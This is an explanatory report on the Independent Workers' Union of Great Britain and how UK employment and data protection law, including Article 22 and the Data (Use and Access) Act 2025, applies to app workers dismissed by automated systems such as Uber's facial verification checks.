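# The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain on UK data protection, automated decisions and employment law

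## What is the IWGB, and which laws protect a worker managed by an app?

The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) is a British trade union for people in low-paid and insecure jobs, including cleaners, foster carers, video game workers, couriers and private hire drivers (drivers of pre-booked cars, including Uber's). Many of its couriers and drivers are app workers, meaning they get their work through a company's app, whatever their legal status. Software assigns their jobs, sets their pay and can close their accounts. The union wants UK law to guarantee human review of account closures, openness about the algorithms, and full employment rights for everyone who does not run their own genuine business. The first two demands fall mostly under data protection law, and the third falls under employment law.

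### The union

Cleaners founded the IWGB in August 2012. According to CAIWU, a cleaners' union whose founders broke away from the IWGB in 2016, the cleaners had first organised inside Unite, where they felt unheard, and then in the Industrial Workers of the World, which they left over politics and control of their own resources. Outsourced workers at the University of London joined in 2013 after a quarrel with the public service union UNISON. CAIWU is not a neutral source because it is a breakaway group, but the regulator's public file on the union, the Certification Officer's *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain*, supports the 2012 date, as it starts with an annual return from that year.

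The IWGB's Couriers and Logistics Branch had already won pay rises at several courier firms, including 17% at CitySprint, when Deliveroo riders in London walked out in August 2016 and a group of them joined (Woodcock and Cant, *Platform Worker Organising at Deliveroo in the UK*, 2022). Many private hire drivers joined in June 2017, when a drivers' body called United Private Hire Drivers became part of the IWGB, as Real Media reported. Its co-founders, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, had taken Uber to court. They later left, and their organisation is now the App Drivers and Couriers Union, a separate body whose positions are easy to mistake for the IWGB's. The IWGB still has a private hire branch, chaired by Nader Awaad.

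The IWGB is small but growing, with 8,460 members at the end of 2025, up from 7,380 a year earlier, according to its *Annual Return for a Trade Union* for 2025. Its income that year was £1.87 million, about a third of it from grants and donations. Henry Chango-Lopez is general secretary and Alex Marshall is president. Both were last elected in September 2023, according to the return.

The IWGB also does not belong to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that includes most large British unions. The TUC's *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026) lists 47 member unions, and the IWGB is not among them. Unite, a TUC affiliate, has almost 1.2 million members. The TUC therefore does not speak for the IWGB on artificial intelligence or employment status, even where the two ask for similar things.

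### How an app manages work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, monitor, assess or end people's work. On a typical delivery or ride-hailing app, the worker logs in, the phone sends their location, and the system offers them a job to accept or decline, without a supervisor taking part.

Pay can change just as impersonally. In August 2016 Deliveroo told riders in London by text message that it would replace their pay of £7 an hour plus £1 a delivery with £3.75 a delivery. A rider who made one delivery in an hour would earn £3.75 instead of £8, and would have to make a little over two and a half deliveries an hour to earn as much as the old rate paid for the same work. The change moved the risk of a quiet evening from the company to the rider. Riders went on strike for six days and delayed the change, but Woodcock and Cant report that Deliveroo later dropped the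 hourly rate across London.

Ride-hailing companies have since introduced dynamic pricing, in which software varies the price from trip to trip. The trade magazine PHTM cites an Oxford University study which found that Uber drivers' pay had declined since the change. Awaad, the branch chair, told the Morning Star that Uber took nearly 75% of the passenger's fare on a colleague's trip. This is one person's account of a single trip and doesn't establish Uber's average share, but it shows why drivers want to know how the software divides a fare.

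A 2021 article on the UK Labour Law Blog describes how systems that monitor workers may also assess them, using the time a task takes, how often a worker turns jobs down, and customer ratings, which can reflect bad luck or a customer's prejudice. One driver for Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, sometimes queued for an hour at the depot for her packages and so began the day behind schedule. Another driver, Stephen Normandin, had his rating collapse after a run of locked gates, inaccessible lockers and customers who did not respond. Amazon then ended his contract by email. He appealed and got a series of emails, each signed with a different name, but never dealt with anyone live.

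The IWGB uses the word "dismissal" for what platforms call "deactivation", the closing of a worker's account. Riders Roovolt, the campaign that the union's courier branch formed in 2019, described Deliveroo's terminations and rider support as "opaque and unfair".

Companies manage people this way partly because of cost, but Woodcock and Cant also point to a legal reason. A company that trains its riders and gives them orders through a supervisor starts to look like an employer, which weakens its case that the riders are self-employed. Controlling riders indirectly through software reduces that risk. It also leaves riders with nobody to complain to, which Woodcock and Cant think is why small grievances at Deliveroo kept building until riders logged off together.

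### Three statuses, and what each is worth

UK employment law sorts working people into three groups, and their rights depend on the group.

An employee works under a contract of employment. To decide whether such a contract exists, tribunals look at how much control the company has, whether the person must do the work themselves, and whether the two sides have duties to each other, such as to offer and accept work. The last test can be difficult for app workers to meet because they can usually log off when they like.

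A limb (b) worker has a legal status between employee and self-employed. The name comes from paragraph (b) of the definition of "worker" in section 230(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996. That paragraph covers someone who, under a contract other than a contract of employment, "undertakes to do or perform personally any work or services" for another party. The other party must not be a "client or customer" of a profession or business that the person carries on. A courier who works for one firm on the firm's terms can fit that description, but a plumber with her own customers and prices does not.

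Everyone else is self-employed, and in the eyes of employment law is running a business.

| Status | Minimum wage | Holiday pay | Collective bargaining | Protection from unfair dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a qualifying period |
| Limb (b) worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-employed | No | No | No statutory right | No |

Collective bargaining here means the statutory process by which a union with enough support can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a tribunal body, to make an employer recognise it and negotiate. The right depends on a separate but similar definition of "worker" in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. A company can choose to bargain with a union of self-employed people, but the law doesn't require it to.

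Much of the litigation concerns the word "personally". If a contract has a substitution clause, which lets the worker send someone else to do the job, the worker has arguably not promised to do anything personally, and the claim to limb (b) status can fail. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a plumber at Pimlico Plumbers was a worker although he could pass jobs on, because he could pass them only to the firm's other plumbers. A right to send almost anyone weakens a claim far more, and the IWGB's Deliveroo riders lost in the same court in 2023 largely on that ground. The company usually drafts the contract, so it can include the clause whether or not riders want it.

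Some proposals for reform would keep the same dividing line. In *Written submission to House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee*, the barristers Glyn, Beale and Caiden suggested that anyone who provides personal service under a contract should count as a worker. An independent business would be one that can freely send a substitute, or that substantially sets the terms on which it provides the service. This would cover many people who now have to argue that they are workers, but a company could still exclude its riders with a broad enough substitution clause.

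Nobody decides a person's status in advance, so someone who thinks the label in their contract is wrong has to bring a claim. The tribunal then looks at how the work was done in practice. Andrew Boxer, a cycle courier whose claim the IWGB supported, worked nine hours a day, five days a week, for a firm called Excel. He could not negotiate his rate or send a replacement, and the tribunal found that he was a worker. His claim was for one week's holiday pay, £321.16. The Uber drivers' case went all the way to the Supreme Court, which ruled in February 2021 that they were workers, as Left Foot Forward reported.

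Winning such a case does not settle other workers' status. By 2017 the delivery firm eCourier had conceded that it misclassified one IWGB member. In August 2025 the law firm Leigh Day (2025) announced a new claim against eCourier for 15 former drivers, also IWGB members, and thought that about 500 people might be eligible to join. The drivers are seeking worker status, which would not protect them from unfair dismissal.

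### Data protection law before 2025

Data protection law covers any living person whose data an organisation holds, whatever their employment status, so a courier whom a tribunal would call self-employed has the same rights under it as a salaried manager. The main laws are the UK GDPR, which is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018.

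Until Parliament rewrote it in 2025, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions had a legal effect on them or affected them in a similarly significant way. The regulation lists the analysis of performance at work as an example of profiling, and losing one's livelihood is clearly a significant effect. A company could still take a solely automated decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if the person had given explicit consent, or if the law authorised it. Article 22 set stricter conditions for sensitive data, which includes the biometric data a company uses to identify someone by their face.

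The exceptions came with safeguards. Where a company relied on contract or consent, the person could ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where it relied on legal authorisation, section 14 of the 2018 Act required the company to tell the person that it had made an automated decision. The person could then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not solely automated, and the company had to report the outcome. The UK Labour Law Blog article treats dismissal as a decision that the law authorises. That seems debatable for app work, where a company would more naturally rely on its contract with the driver, but the worker could ask for a person to look at the case either way.

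Article 22's weak point was that it covered only decisions made "solely" by automated means. Any meaningful human involvement took a decision outside the article, and the worker lost the right to human review. When drivers challenged Uber in the Netherlands under the same wording, a court in Amsterdam at first found that staff had investigated the software's fraud alerts, and that this was enough human involvement. In 2023 the appeal court disagreed about several of the dismissals, where it thought the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Dutch judgments do not bind British courts, but the disagreement between two courts over much the same facts suggests how hard it would be for a driver, who sees only the email, to know whether Article 22 applied.

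A driver's main way to find out is a subject access request under Article 15. Anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. If the organisation makes solely automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, it must also disclose that fact and give "meaningful information" about the logic, along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. In a claim of this kind, a Dutch court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how its algorithm calculated deductions from drivers' earnings.

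Individuals have to pursue access requests themselves, though. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, two technology law scholars quoted in the same article, observed that these requests take enormous time and persistence, and that mainly journalists and insiders use them well. A union can help a courier who works 60 hours a week and has little time to pursue a request.

A worker whose request or objection was refused or ignored could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which can fine an organisation and order it to comply. Courts can make similar orders and award compensation, including for distress, which unfair dismissal awards do not cover.

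### Why the union lobbies on both

On almost everything else, unfair dismissal law would give a deactivated worker more protection than Article 22 did. The employer must show that the main reason for the dismissal is one the law accepts, such as misconduct or poor performance, and must have acted reasonably. In practice, the employer should investigate, show the employee the evidence, hear their side and offer an appeal to someone impartial. The UK Labour Law Blog article concludes that a fully automated dismissal could hardly ever pass these tests, since an algorithm cannot consider a worker's explanation that there was a queue at the depot. Article 22 required much less, because a company could comply by assigning a person to the case and having them confirm the decision.

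But only employees can claim unfair dismissal, and most of them need two years' service first, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts to six months from January 2027. The people most likely to be dismissed by software are therefore among the least likely to have this right. Awaad said of his own trade that without that protection, "drivers see their entire livelihoods go up in smoke".

Some workers can also use discrimination law. According to a motion in the UK Parliament, the IWGB was backing a tribunal claim for indirect race discrimination over the use of facial recognition to dismiss drivers. Discrimination law helps only workers who can connect their dismissal to race or another protected characteristic. Data rights may be the main recourse for a driver who wants to know why the app stopped working and to dispute the decision with a person. Those rights were also at risk, because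 in September 2021 the government began consulting on whether to remove Article 22. The IWGB thus had reason to defend its members' data rights while it pressed for the employment status they lacked.

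## What does the IWGB demand when an app dismisses a worker?

The IWGB asks app companies to follow roughly the same steps before closing a worker's account that an employer follows before dismissing an employee. It wants them to give reasons and evidence, hear the worker's side with a union representative present, and allow an appeal. It also wants them to disclose how their algorithms decide on pay, work and dismissals. The union has made these demands mostly to the companies, which tend to answer that people already review such decisions.

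### Clapped and Scrapped

The union's main campaign on dismissals, Clapped and Scrapped, began in late 2020. The name refers to the public applause for key workers during the first Covid-19 lockdown. Marshall (2020), in *Couriers are essential workers and deserve essential rights*, wrote that the IWGB had seen a rise in terminations during the pandemic, often with no evidence of wrongdoing by the worker. The campaign called for a living wage, workers' rights, union representation and "a fair terminations process".

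The courier and private hire branches defined a fair process as one with a hearing, union representation and an appeal. According to TaxiPoint's *Over 60 MPs now backing campaign*, they drew on the advice of Acas, the public body that publishes guidance on workplace disputes. Acas wrote its code on dismissals for employers and employees, so the union was asking companies to voluntarily adopt a procedure they would have to take seriously if their riders and drivers were employees. The campaign also complained that neither Uber nor Deliveroo said clearly what conduct could lead to someone losing their account.

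Andrei Donisa, who had driven for Uber in London for several years, lost access to his account in October 2020 after a customer alleged that someone else was driving. He said he had been wearing a face mask, and that Uber stopped him working for weeks without contacting him first. In TaxiPoint's *App workers to protest outside Uber London HQ*, a courier named Edson said Deliveroo dismissed him after two and a half years for slow deliveries, although he admitted to only one or two late ones. George Ibekwe said Uber gave him no chance to answer a customer's complaint. The Big Issue's *'Cold and callous'* dates his case to 2017, before the campaign began, and reports that Transport for London, which licenses the capital's drivers, also suspended his licence. He won his appeal three months later but was still in debt in 2021.

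These are the workers' own accounts. Deliveroo called the claims "inaccurate" in The Independent's *Uber and Deliveroo drivers protest over hundreds of ‘unfair’ dismissals*, and said it first emails riders a warning and ends the contract only if the behaviour continues. That would be fairer than dismissal without notice, but a rider could receive several warnings without a hearing in which to explain that the app had failed or the restaurant was slow.

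Ian Byrne, the Labour MP for Liverpool West Derby, took the campaign to Parliament on 9 November 2020 with Early Day Motion 1110. MPs sign these motions to show support for a cause, but the Commons rarely debates them and they have no legal force. *Dismissals of app-based courier and private hire driver workers* (UK Parliament, 2020) condemns the "opaque and unjust process" by which companies can permanently block people from their accounts, and mentions dismissals that follow app faults, traffic delays or unfounded customer allegations. It calls on all app-based companies to hold a hearing before dismissal and to allow an appeal with union representation.

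Ian Byrne MP reported 66 signatures before an online rally with couriers and drivers that December, and the total eventually reached 72. Most signatories were Labour members, but they also included the Conservative Sir Peter Bottomley, the Democratic Unionist Jim Shannon and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey.

The motion did not call for legislation or mention algorithms or data protection. Byrne later said that the country needed "far stronger protections". The TUC, not the IWGB, asked for a legal right to human review of high-risk decisions, as BBC's *AI at work* reported in March 2021. Marshall's article pointed towards a legal change on employment status, because he blamed companies for "misclassifying couriers as self-employed". Since app workers could not claim unfair dismissal, the campaign for hearings had to rely on persuasion and bad publicity.

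By July 2021 the union had made representations for more than 200 people to Uber, Deliveroo, Bolt, Stuart, Free Now and Ola, apparently with little success. It said that in the vast majority of cases the company neither investigated nor allowed an appeal. On 26 July it protested outside Uber's London headquarters and demanded that companies reinstate unfairly dismissed workers. The figure covers only people who went to the union for help, so it doesn't show how common account closures were or how many were wrong.

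### The claim against Uber over facial verification

Many of those complaints involved Uber's Real-Time ID Check. Workers submit a selfie through the app, and Microsoft software compares it with their profile photo. Uber introduced the check in April 2020, when it was trying to keep its London licence after Transport for London raised safety concerns.

In October 2021 the IWGB backed an employment tribunal claim by a black driver who had worked through Uber from 2016 until April 2021. The Guardian's *Ex-Uber driver takes legal action over ‘racist’ face-recognition software* (2021) reports his allegation that Uber illegally deactivated his account after facial recognition software failed to verify his identity. The union said that at least 35 other drivers had lost their registration with Uber through similar errors since the start of the pandemic. EachOther's *Uber faces legal action over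 racist facial recognition software* quotes the union's general secretary, Chango-Lopez, as saying that Uber "must urgently scrap this racist algorithm" and reinstate the drivers. The union also called a 24-hour boycott of the app.

The main legal ground was indirect race discrimination, which occurs when a company applies a practice to everyone that puts people of a particular race at a disadvantage, and can't justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The driver therefore had to show the disadvantage, but not that Uber intended to treat black drivers worse. Uber could argue that passenger safety justified the check. Carey's *Union files claim against Uber over alleged racial bias* describes two further claims, for holiday pay and the minimum wage before March 2021, when Uber agreed to provide both. The Supreme Court's ruling that Uber drivers were workers had made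 the case possible.

The evidence of bias was indirect. The union alleged that Uber's check was five times more likely to get darker-skinned workers dismissed, though Carey gives no source for the figure. The union also cited 2018 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a similar version of the software, which found error rates of 20.8% for darker-skinned women, 6% for darker-skinned men and zero for white men. But that research measured how often software misjudged a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from matching two photographs of the same person. The figures therefore gave reason to suspect the check but did not measure how often it failed.

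The make-up of the workforce also makes it harder to show that the check puts minority drivers at a disadvantage. City AM's *Uber strike over ‘racist’ facial recognition algorithm as case heads to tribunal* put the share of Uber's London drivers from ethnic minorities at 95%, so nearly everyone Uber dismissed in London would belong to a minority even if the software worked equally well on every face. Ideally, the driver would have had the check's failure rates for different groups, but Uber was much more likely than he was to have access to them.

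Uber called the claims "completely unfounded". It said drivers could choose to have a person verify their picture, and that if they chose the software, at least two people reviewed the case before any decision to remove them. The tribunal listed a preliminary hearing for 28 February 2022. There appears to be no public record of a judgment or settlement, so the case did not establish whether the check discriminated.

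### Manjang v Uber Eats

A similar case backed by another union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), did reach an outcome. The ADCU announced tribunal claims for Pa Edrissa Manjang, a former Uber Eats courier, and Imran Javaid Raja, a former Uber driver. Privacy International's *Lawsuit challenges Uber's facial recognition ID verification* describes the IWGB's and ADCU's actions as one, and reports that the East London Employment Tribunal refused Uber's request to strike out the discrimination claim. That decision appears to have been made in Manjang's case.

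Uber Eats repeatedly asked Manjang to verify his identity. Irwin Mitchell's *Uber Eats compensates driver* reports that every photo he sent was of himself and that his appearance had not obviously changed. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches". The ADCU and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, helped to fund his claim. In 2024 the Commission announced that he had received a financial settlement, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was biased.

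The Commission's chairwoman, Baroness Falkner, was particularly concerned that nobody had told Manjang his account was being deactivated or given him a clear way to challenge the technology. The IWGB had been making a similar complaint since 2020. But the union also wanted companies to restore dismissed workers' accounts, which a payment does not do. In April 2026, an Australian tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a driver's account, according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*.

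### The January 2025 letter

The IWGB was already complaining about secrecy around algorithms during its Clapped and Scrapped campaign. The Information Commissioner's Office had written to Deliveroo to ask what information it used in automated decisions, and the IWGB said the company had given no meaningful response. The union said couriers still did not know what could get them dismissed or how Deliveroo used their data.

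In January 2025 twelve British and European organisations sent an open letter to Deliveroo, Just Eat Takeaway and Uber. Moss (2025), in *Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber face calls for app transparency*, lists the IWGB among the signatories, along with the ADCU, the TUC and Amnesty International. The campaign group Privacy International published the text as Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*. It makes three recommendations:

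1. Companies should maintain a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers.
2. They should accompany every algorithmic decision with the most important reasons for it and an explanation of how to challenge it.
3. They should let workers, their representatives and public interest groups test how the algorithms work.

The letter's recommendations go further than Article 22 did in some ways. The second covers all algorithmic decisions, including those about pay and the allocation of work, whether or not a person was involved. The third would let a union examine a whole system, whereas a subject access request gives a worker only their own data. Such testing might have produced the failure rates that the 2021 claim needed. But the letter asks companies to act voluntarily and would give workers no new legal rights. In March 2026, Privacy International published a follow-up without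 the IWGB, *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, which offers platforms more detailed examples of good practice.

None of the replies Moss quotes accepts any of the recommendations. Deliveroo said that its website explains how it offers orders and calculates fees, and that riders can put questions to a support team. Uber said it already shares information about how it matches drivers with customers and sets prices. Just Eat talked about its couriers' earnings and the events where it meets them, but did not address algorithms. A general description of how fees work doesn't tell a dismissed rider why the company closed their account.

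### Do people already review these decisions?

Deliveroo also told Moss that its staff always review a termination for suspicious activity, so the decision is "not automatic". Workers can do little to check such assurances. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, investigated Just Eat's deactivation of couriers over alleged misconduct. Its report *Just Beat It!* (2023) concluded that Just Eat had not adequately substantiated any of the allegations and had withheld meaningful explanations as trade secrets. Cansu Safak, who worked on the cases, complained in The Irish Times' *Fired by AI?* (2023) that the company claimed a human had reviewed them but gave no evidence.

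Even a real review may not protect the worker. Abiodun Ogunyemi, an Uber Eats courier in Manchester, let his hair and beard grow during lockdown and began failing the face check around October 2020. He failed it several times over the following months, and a person quickly verified him. When he failed again in March 2021, Uber Eats asked whether anyone else was using his account. He said no, but suggested adding his wife, who had her own Uber account. The next day, after he had made 4,993 deliveries, the company suspended him and said the mismatch indicated account sharing. He tried for weeks to appeal and got the same standard messages. He also asked the IWGB for help, but nothing changed.

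A reviewer may have taken his remark about his wife to mean that they shared the account. If so, a short conversation might have cleared it up. Uber's promise of two human reviews doesn't guarantee one, because two people can compare photographs without speaking to the driver. The IWGB is therefore asking for more than human review when it demands a hearing.

A regulator has also found that Uber made some decisions without human review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company about €825 million over deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some cases of suspected fraud and low customer ratings. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver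 suspensions* reports that Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations, said it would appeal, and said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million* (2026). The fine did not concern facial checks or British drivers, so it does not disprove what Uber said about the Real-Time ID Check, but it makes Uber's general assurances from that period harder to accept without evidence.

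The companies have a stronger case when they say they have to stop account sharing. Smythe's *‘I Live in Constant Fear’* (2025) describes account renting as widespread and includes an interview with an asylum seeker who paid £120 a week to use another rider's Deliveroo account. The government has also pushed companies to do more. In June 2025 Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat agreed to step up facial verification, and Just Eat said it would move from monthly to daily checks, according to the UK government's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the law on right-to-work checks had expanded to cover businesses that use individual subcontractors.

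More checks will also produce more mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly rejects a genuine rider once in every 1,000 checks. With 12 checks a year, about 1% of riders would face at least one false rejection. With a check on each of 250 working days, about 22% would. These figures assume that errors are random, but in practice the software would probably make repeated errors with the people whose faces are hardest to match. Not every false rejection would end in dismissal, but a company that checks riders daily needs a quick and reliable way to correct its errors.

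The IWGB does not appear to have published a position on the extra checks. Its existing demands would let a company investigate account sharing and dismiss people for it, as long as it heard them first. A company might reasonably suspend an account while it investigates, but an app worker usually earns nothing during a suspension, and Donisa's complaint was about weeks without work. Riders were still describing the same problem in 2025. The University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’* quotes researchers who found that platforms suspended people without notice or a route to appeal. "The app stops giving you jobs, and you don't know why," a Brazilian rider told them.

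## What was at stake for app workers in the data bills, and what became law?

Between 2021 and 2025, two governments rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Under the old Article 22, a company needed a specific justification before it let software alone make a decision as serious as a dismissal. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the DUA Act), it usually no longer needs one, but it must still tell the person about the decision and let them ask for human review. An earlier bill, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), would have made much the same change and also weakened access requests and impact assessments. The IWGB took little visible part in the debate over either bill.

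### What the IWGB said about the bills

The IWGB appears to have made no public statement on the DPDI Bill. It is not among the 26 signatories of a March 2023 open letter against the Bill. It also does not appear on a December 2024 letter about automated decisions, which campaigners sent while Parliament was considering the DUA Act. The union doesn't seem to have commented on the Act since it passed.

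The IWGB was, however, complaining about the kind of decision the bills covered. In November 2022, Byline Times (2022) reported that the IWGB saw a "pattern" of companies dismissing black and minority ethnic drivers and couriers after failed face checks. Uber again said that people reviewed such cases. If their review was meaningful, Article 22 did not cover those dismissals and the Bill would have changed little for the drivers.

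Several larger unions were more active on data rights, though with reservations. *What do data rights do for workers?* (Dencik, Brand and Murphy, 2024) draws on interviews in 2021 with officials from 15 British unions. Many officials thought data rights were most useful when a union could build them into a collective agreement, and one from Prospect complained that data protection law deals with individuals rather than groups. The IWGB was not one of the 15, and the researchers deliberately looked beyond the gig economy, so their findings can't explain its silence. The arguments against the bills therefore have to come from other organisations.

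### What drivers won in Amsterdam

The best-known attempts to use Article 22 against an app company took place in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The ADCU, not the IWGB, supported the British drivers who sued there.

Their most striking victory came in April 2021. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court treated Uber's decisions as solely automated, annulled them and gave the company a week to restore the drivers' accounts. Uber had not defended the case, so the court gave a default judgment without testing the evidence about how the company had reached its decisions. The ruling is useful evidence of how strong the remedy could be, but weaker evidence of how easily a driver could get it.

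Uber did contest a similar case and won at first, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the human involvement in several of the dismissals was little more than symbolic. In *Automated Hiring and Firing*, an article for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, Ricci (2025) recounts that Uber had not adequately explained what its staff did, and that it had not contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

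On that reasoning, a company can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software finds. It may need to hear from the driver first, which is close to what the IWGB demands. But the ruling did not come until 2023, and the drivers needed evidence about Uber's internal procedures. Computer Weekly reported that Worker Info Exchange had complained that superficial human review let companies escape Article 22. In its cases against Just Eat, Worker Info Exchange helped couriers combine Article 22 with their rights to obtain their data and to learn the logic behind a decision. Weaker access rights would therefore have made Article 22 harder to use, even if its wording had stayed the same.

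### The government's case

The Conservative government's consultation in autumn 2021, which drew 2,924 responses, included a proposal to remove Article 22. *Data* (2022), the government's official reply, acknowledges that the vast majority of those who answered that question opposed the removal. Many said that the right to human review was a key safeguard. The government dropped the proposal in June 2022 and said it would instead recast the article as "a right to specific safeguards, rather than as a general prohibition".

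The government mainly argued that the existing law was unclear and held back useful technology. Respondents had told it that they did not know how much human involvement would stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. It thought clearer rules would encourage companies to use artificial intelligence, while safeguards would protect the people affected. It also wanted to replace prescribed paperwork with procedures that each organisation could fit to its own risks, which it said would particularly help smaller firms.

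The technology industry's trade body, techUK, supported wider use of automated decisions. One of its examples was the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which cut turnaround time by 90% by using automation to sort and digitise paper letters. This is weak evidence for relaxing the rules on dismissals, because sorting a letter probably doesn't have a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone, so Article 22 would not have prevented it.

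Ministers could reasonably say that people would keep the protections they were most likely to use. In Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023), the minister told MPs who wanted more transparency that the Bill already required companies to inform people as soon as practicable after an automated decision and to include what they would need to contest it. Such a duty could be more useful than a prohibition with wide exceptions to a courier who has received only a standard email.

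### What the DPDI Bill would have changed

The government introduced the DPDI Bill in July 2022 and replaced it with a second version in March 2023. The Bill would have let companies take most solely automated decisions if they provided safeguards, and would have kept the stricter conditions only for decisions that used sensitive data. *The UK plans to liberalise automated decision-making* (2023), by the law firm Freshfields, described this as a significant liberalisation.

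The Bill would also have made it easier to refuse a subject access request. A company could already refuse one that was "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Bill would have changed the test to "vexatious or excessive" and let the company take its own resources into account when applying it. A dismissed courier's request for data to use against the company would not necessarily have been vexatious, but the company could more easily have argued that it was.

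Finally, the Bill would have weakened data protection impact assessments, which require an organisation to examine the risks of a system before using it. Under the existing law, the organisation must also seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, where appropriate. Most respondents to the consultation had found the assessments helpful, but the government decided to replace them with something more flexible. Unions would have lost one of their few chances under data protection law to comment on a system before it was used to dismiss anyone.

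The TUC opposed all of these changes. In June 2023, TUC's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023) called on MPs to vote against the weaker protections on automated decisions, the "new barriers to subject access requests" and the removal of consultation rights. Mary Towers of the TUC had given evidence to a Commons committee the month before, alongside Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect. She cited polling in which about 60% of workers believed their workplace monitored them in some way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2023). The poll measured workers' perceptions, and monitoring is much broader than automated dismissal, so the result is weak evidence of how many people the change to Article 22 would have affected.

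In March 2024, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) backed cross-party amendments to the Bill in the Lords that would have required algorithmic impact assessments specifically for workplaces. The legal charity Public Law Project was more concerned with the state's use of algorithms. Selman and Leslie (2024) argued on its behalf in *House of Lords must act now to stop Data Bill weakening rights* that the Bill would make it harder for people to know how public bodies had reached decisions about them.

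The Bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, rather than being defeated in a vote over these arguments. The prime minister had called a general election in May 2024, and Parliament did not include the Bill among those it hurried through in its last days, a period known as the wash-up.

### What the DUA Act kept and dropped

The new Labour government introduced its own data bill in October 2024. Open Rights Group complained in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* that it "rehashes many of the provisions" of the old bill. This was largely true of the provisions on automated decisions. But the government left out two changes that the TUC had opposed in 2023, the "vexatious" test for access requests and the weaker impact assessments, and neither became law.

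The Act became law on 19 June 2025. It replaces Article 22 with four new articles:

- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It also defines a significant decision, in much the same terms as before.
- **Article 22B** restricts significant automated decisions that use special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or trade union membership.
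- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The company must give the person information about the decision, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- **Article 22D** gives ministers powers to make further rules.

Where no special category data is involved, a company can now let software decide alone on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. These include the company's own legitimate interests, provided that the person's interests do not outweigh them. The exception is a new list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, which a company does not have to weigh against the person's interests. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the change to widen the use of automated decisions in recruitment, performance management and disciplinary action.

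A parliamentarian who had proposed amendments to the bill argued in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* that experience already showed the need for stronger protection. One example was Frank, a system that Deliveroo used to manage more than 8,000 riders in Italy and that the Italian data protection authority found unlawful. Ricci's more basic objection is that, although the safeguards survive, workers no longer have a general right to refuse automated decisions. Each worker therefore has to challenge a bad decision after already losing work because of it.

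#### How much human involvement is meaningful?

The new definition turns an interpretation of the word "solely" into an explicit test. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. But the Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case, whether they must be able to overrule the software, or whether they must speak to the worker. A British court could adopt the Amsterdam appeal court's reasoning but is not bound by it.

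Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could, for example, say that an employee confirming the software's result is enough, which would put such decisions outside the safeguards. Or they could rule out such token checks. Ricci warns that ministers can "arbitrarily change or restrict" the safeguards, but the Act appears to let them add to or clarify the list in Article 22C, not remove anything from it. The power to define human involvement therefore seems the greater risk to app workers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but can't normally amend them.

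#### Access requests

The Act entitles people only to the data that an organisation can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. Chambers' *The new Data Use and Access Act 2025* describes this as codifying an existing principle, and notes that the law treats it as having applied since 1 January 2024. Organisations can also pause the one-month deadline in some cases, such as when they need to confirm who is asking. Ricci fears that companies will use both rules to delay, and that those with badly kept records will benefit from keeping them badly. The records of one dismissal should be easy to find, but a courier who wanted years of job offers to look for discrimination could face more resistance under the search limit.

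#### Commencement and guidance

Several of the provisions most relevant to employers, including the new rules on automated decisions, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* (Margolis, 2026). More are scheduled for 19 June 2026, including a duty on each organisation to give people a way to complain about the organisation's use of personal data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

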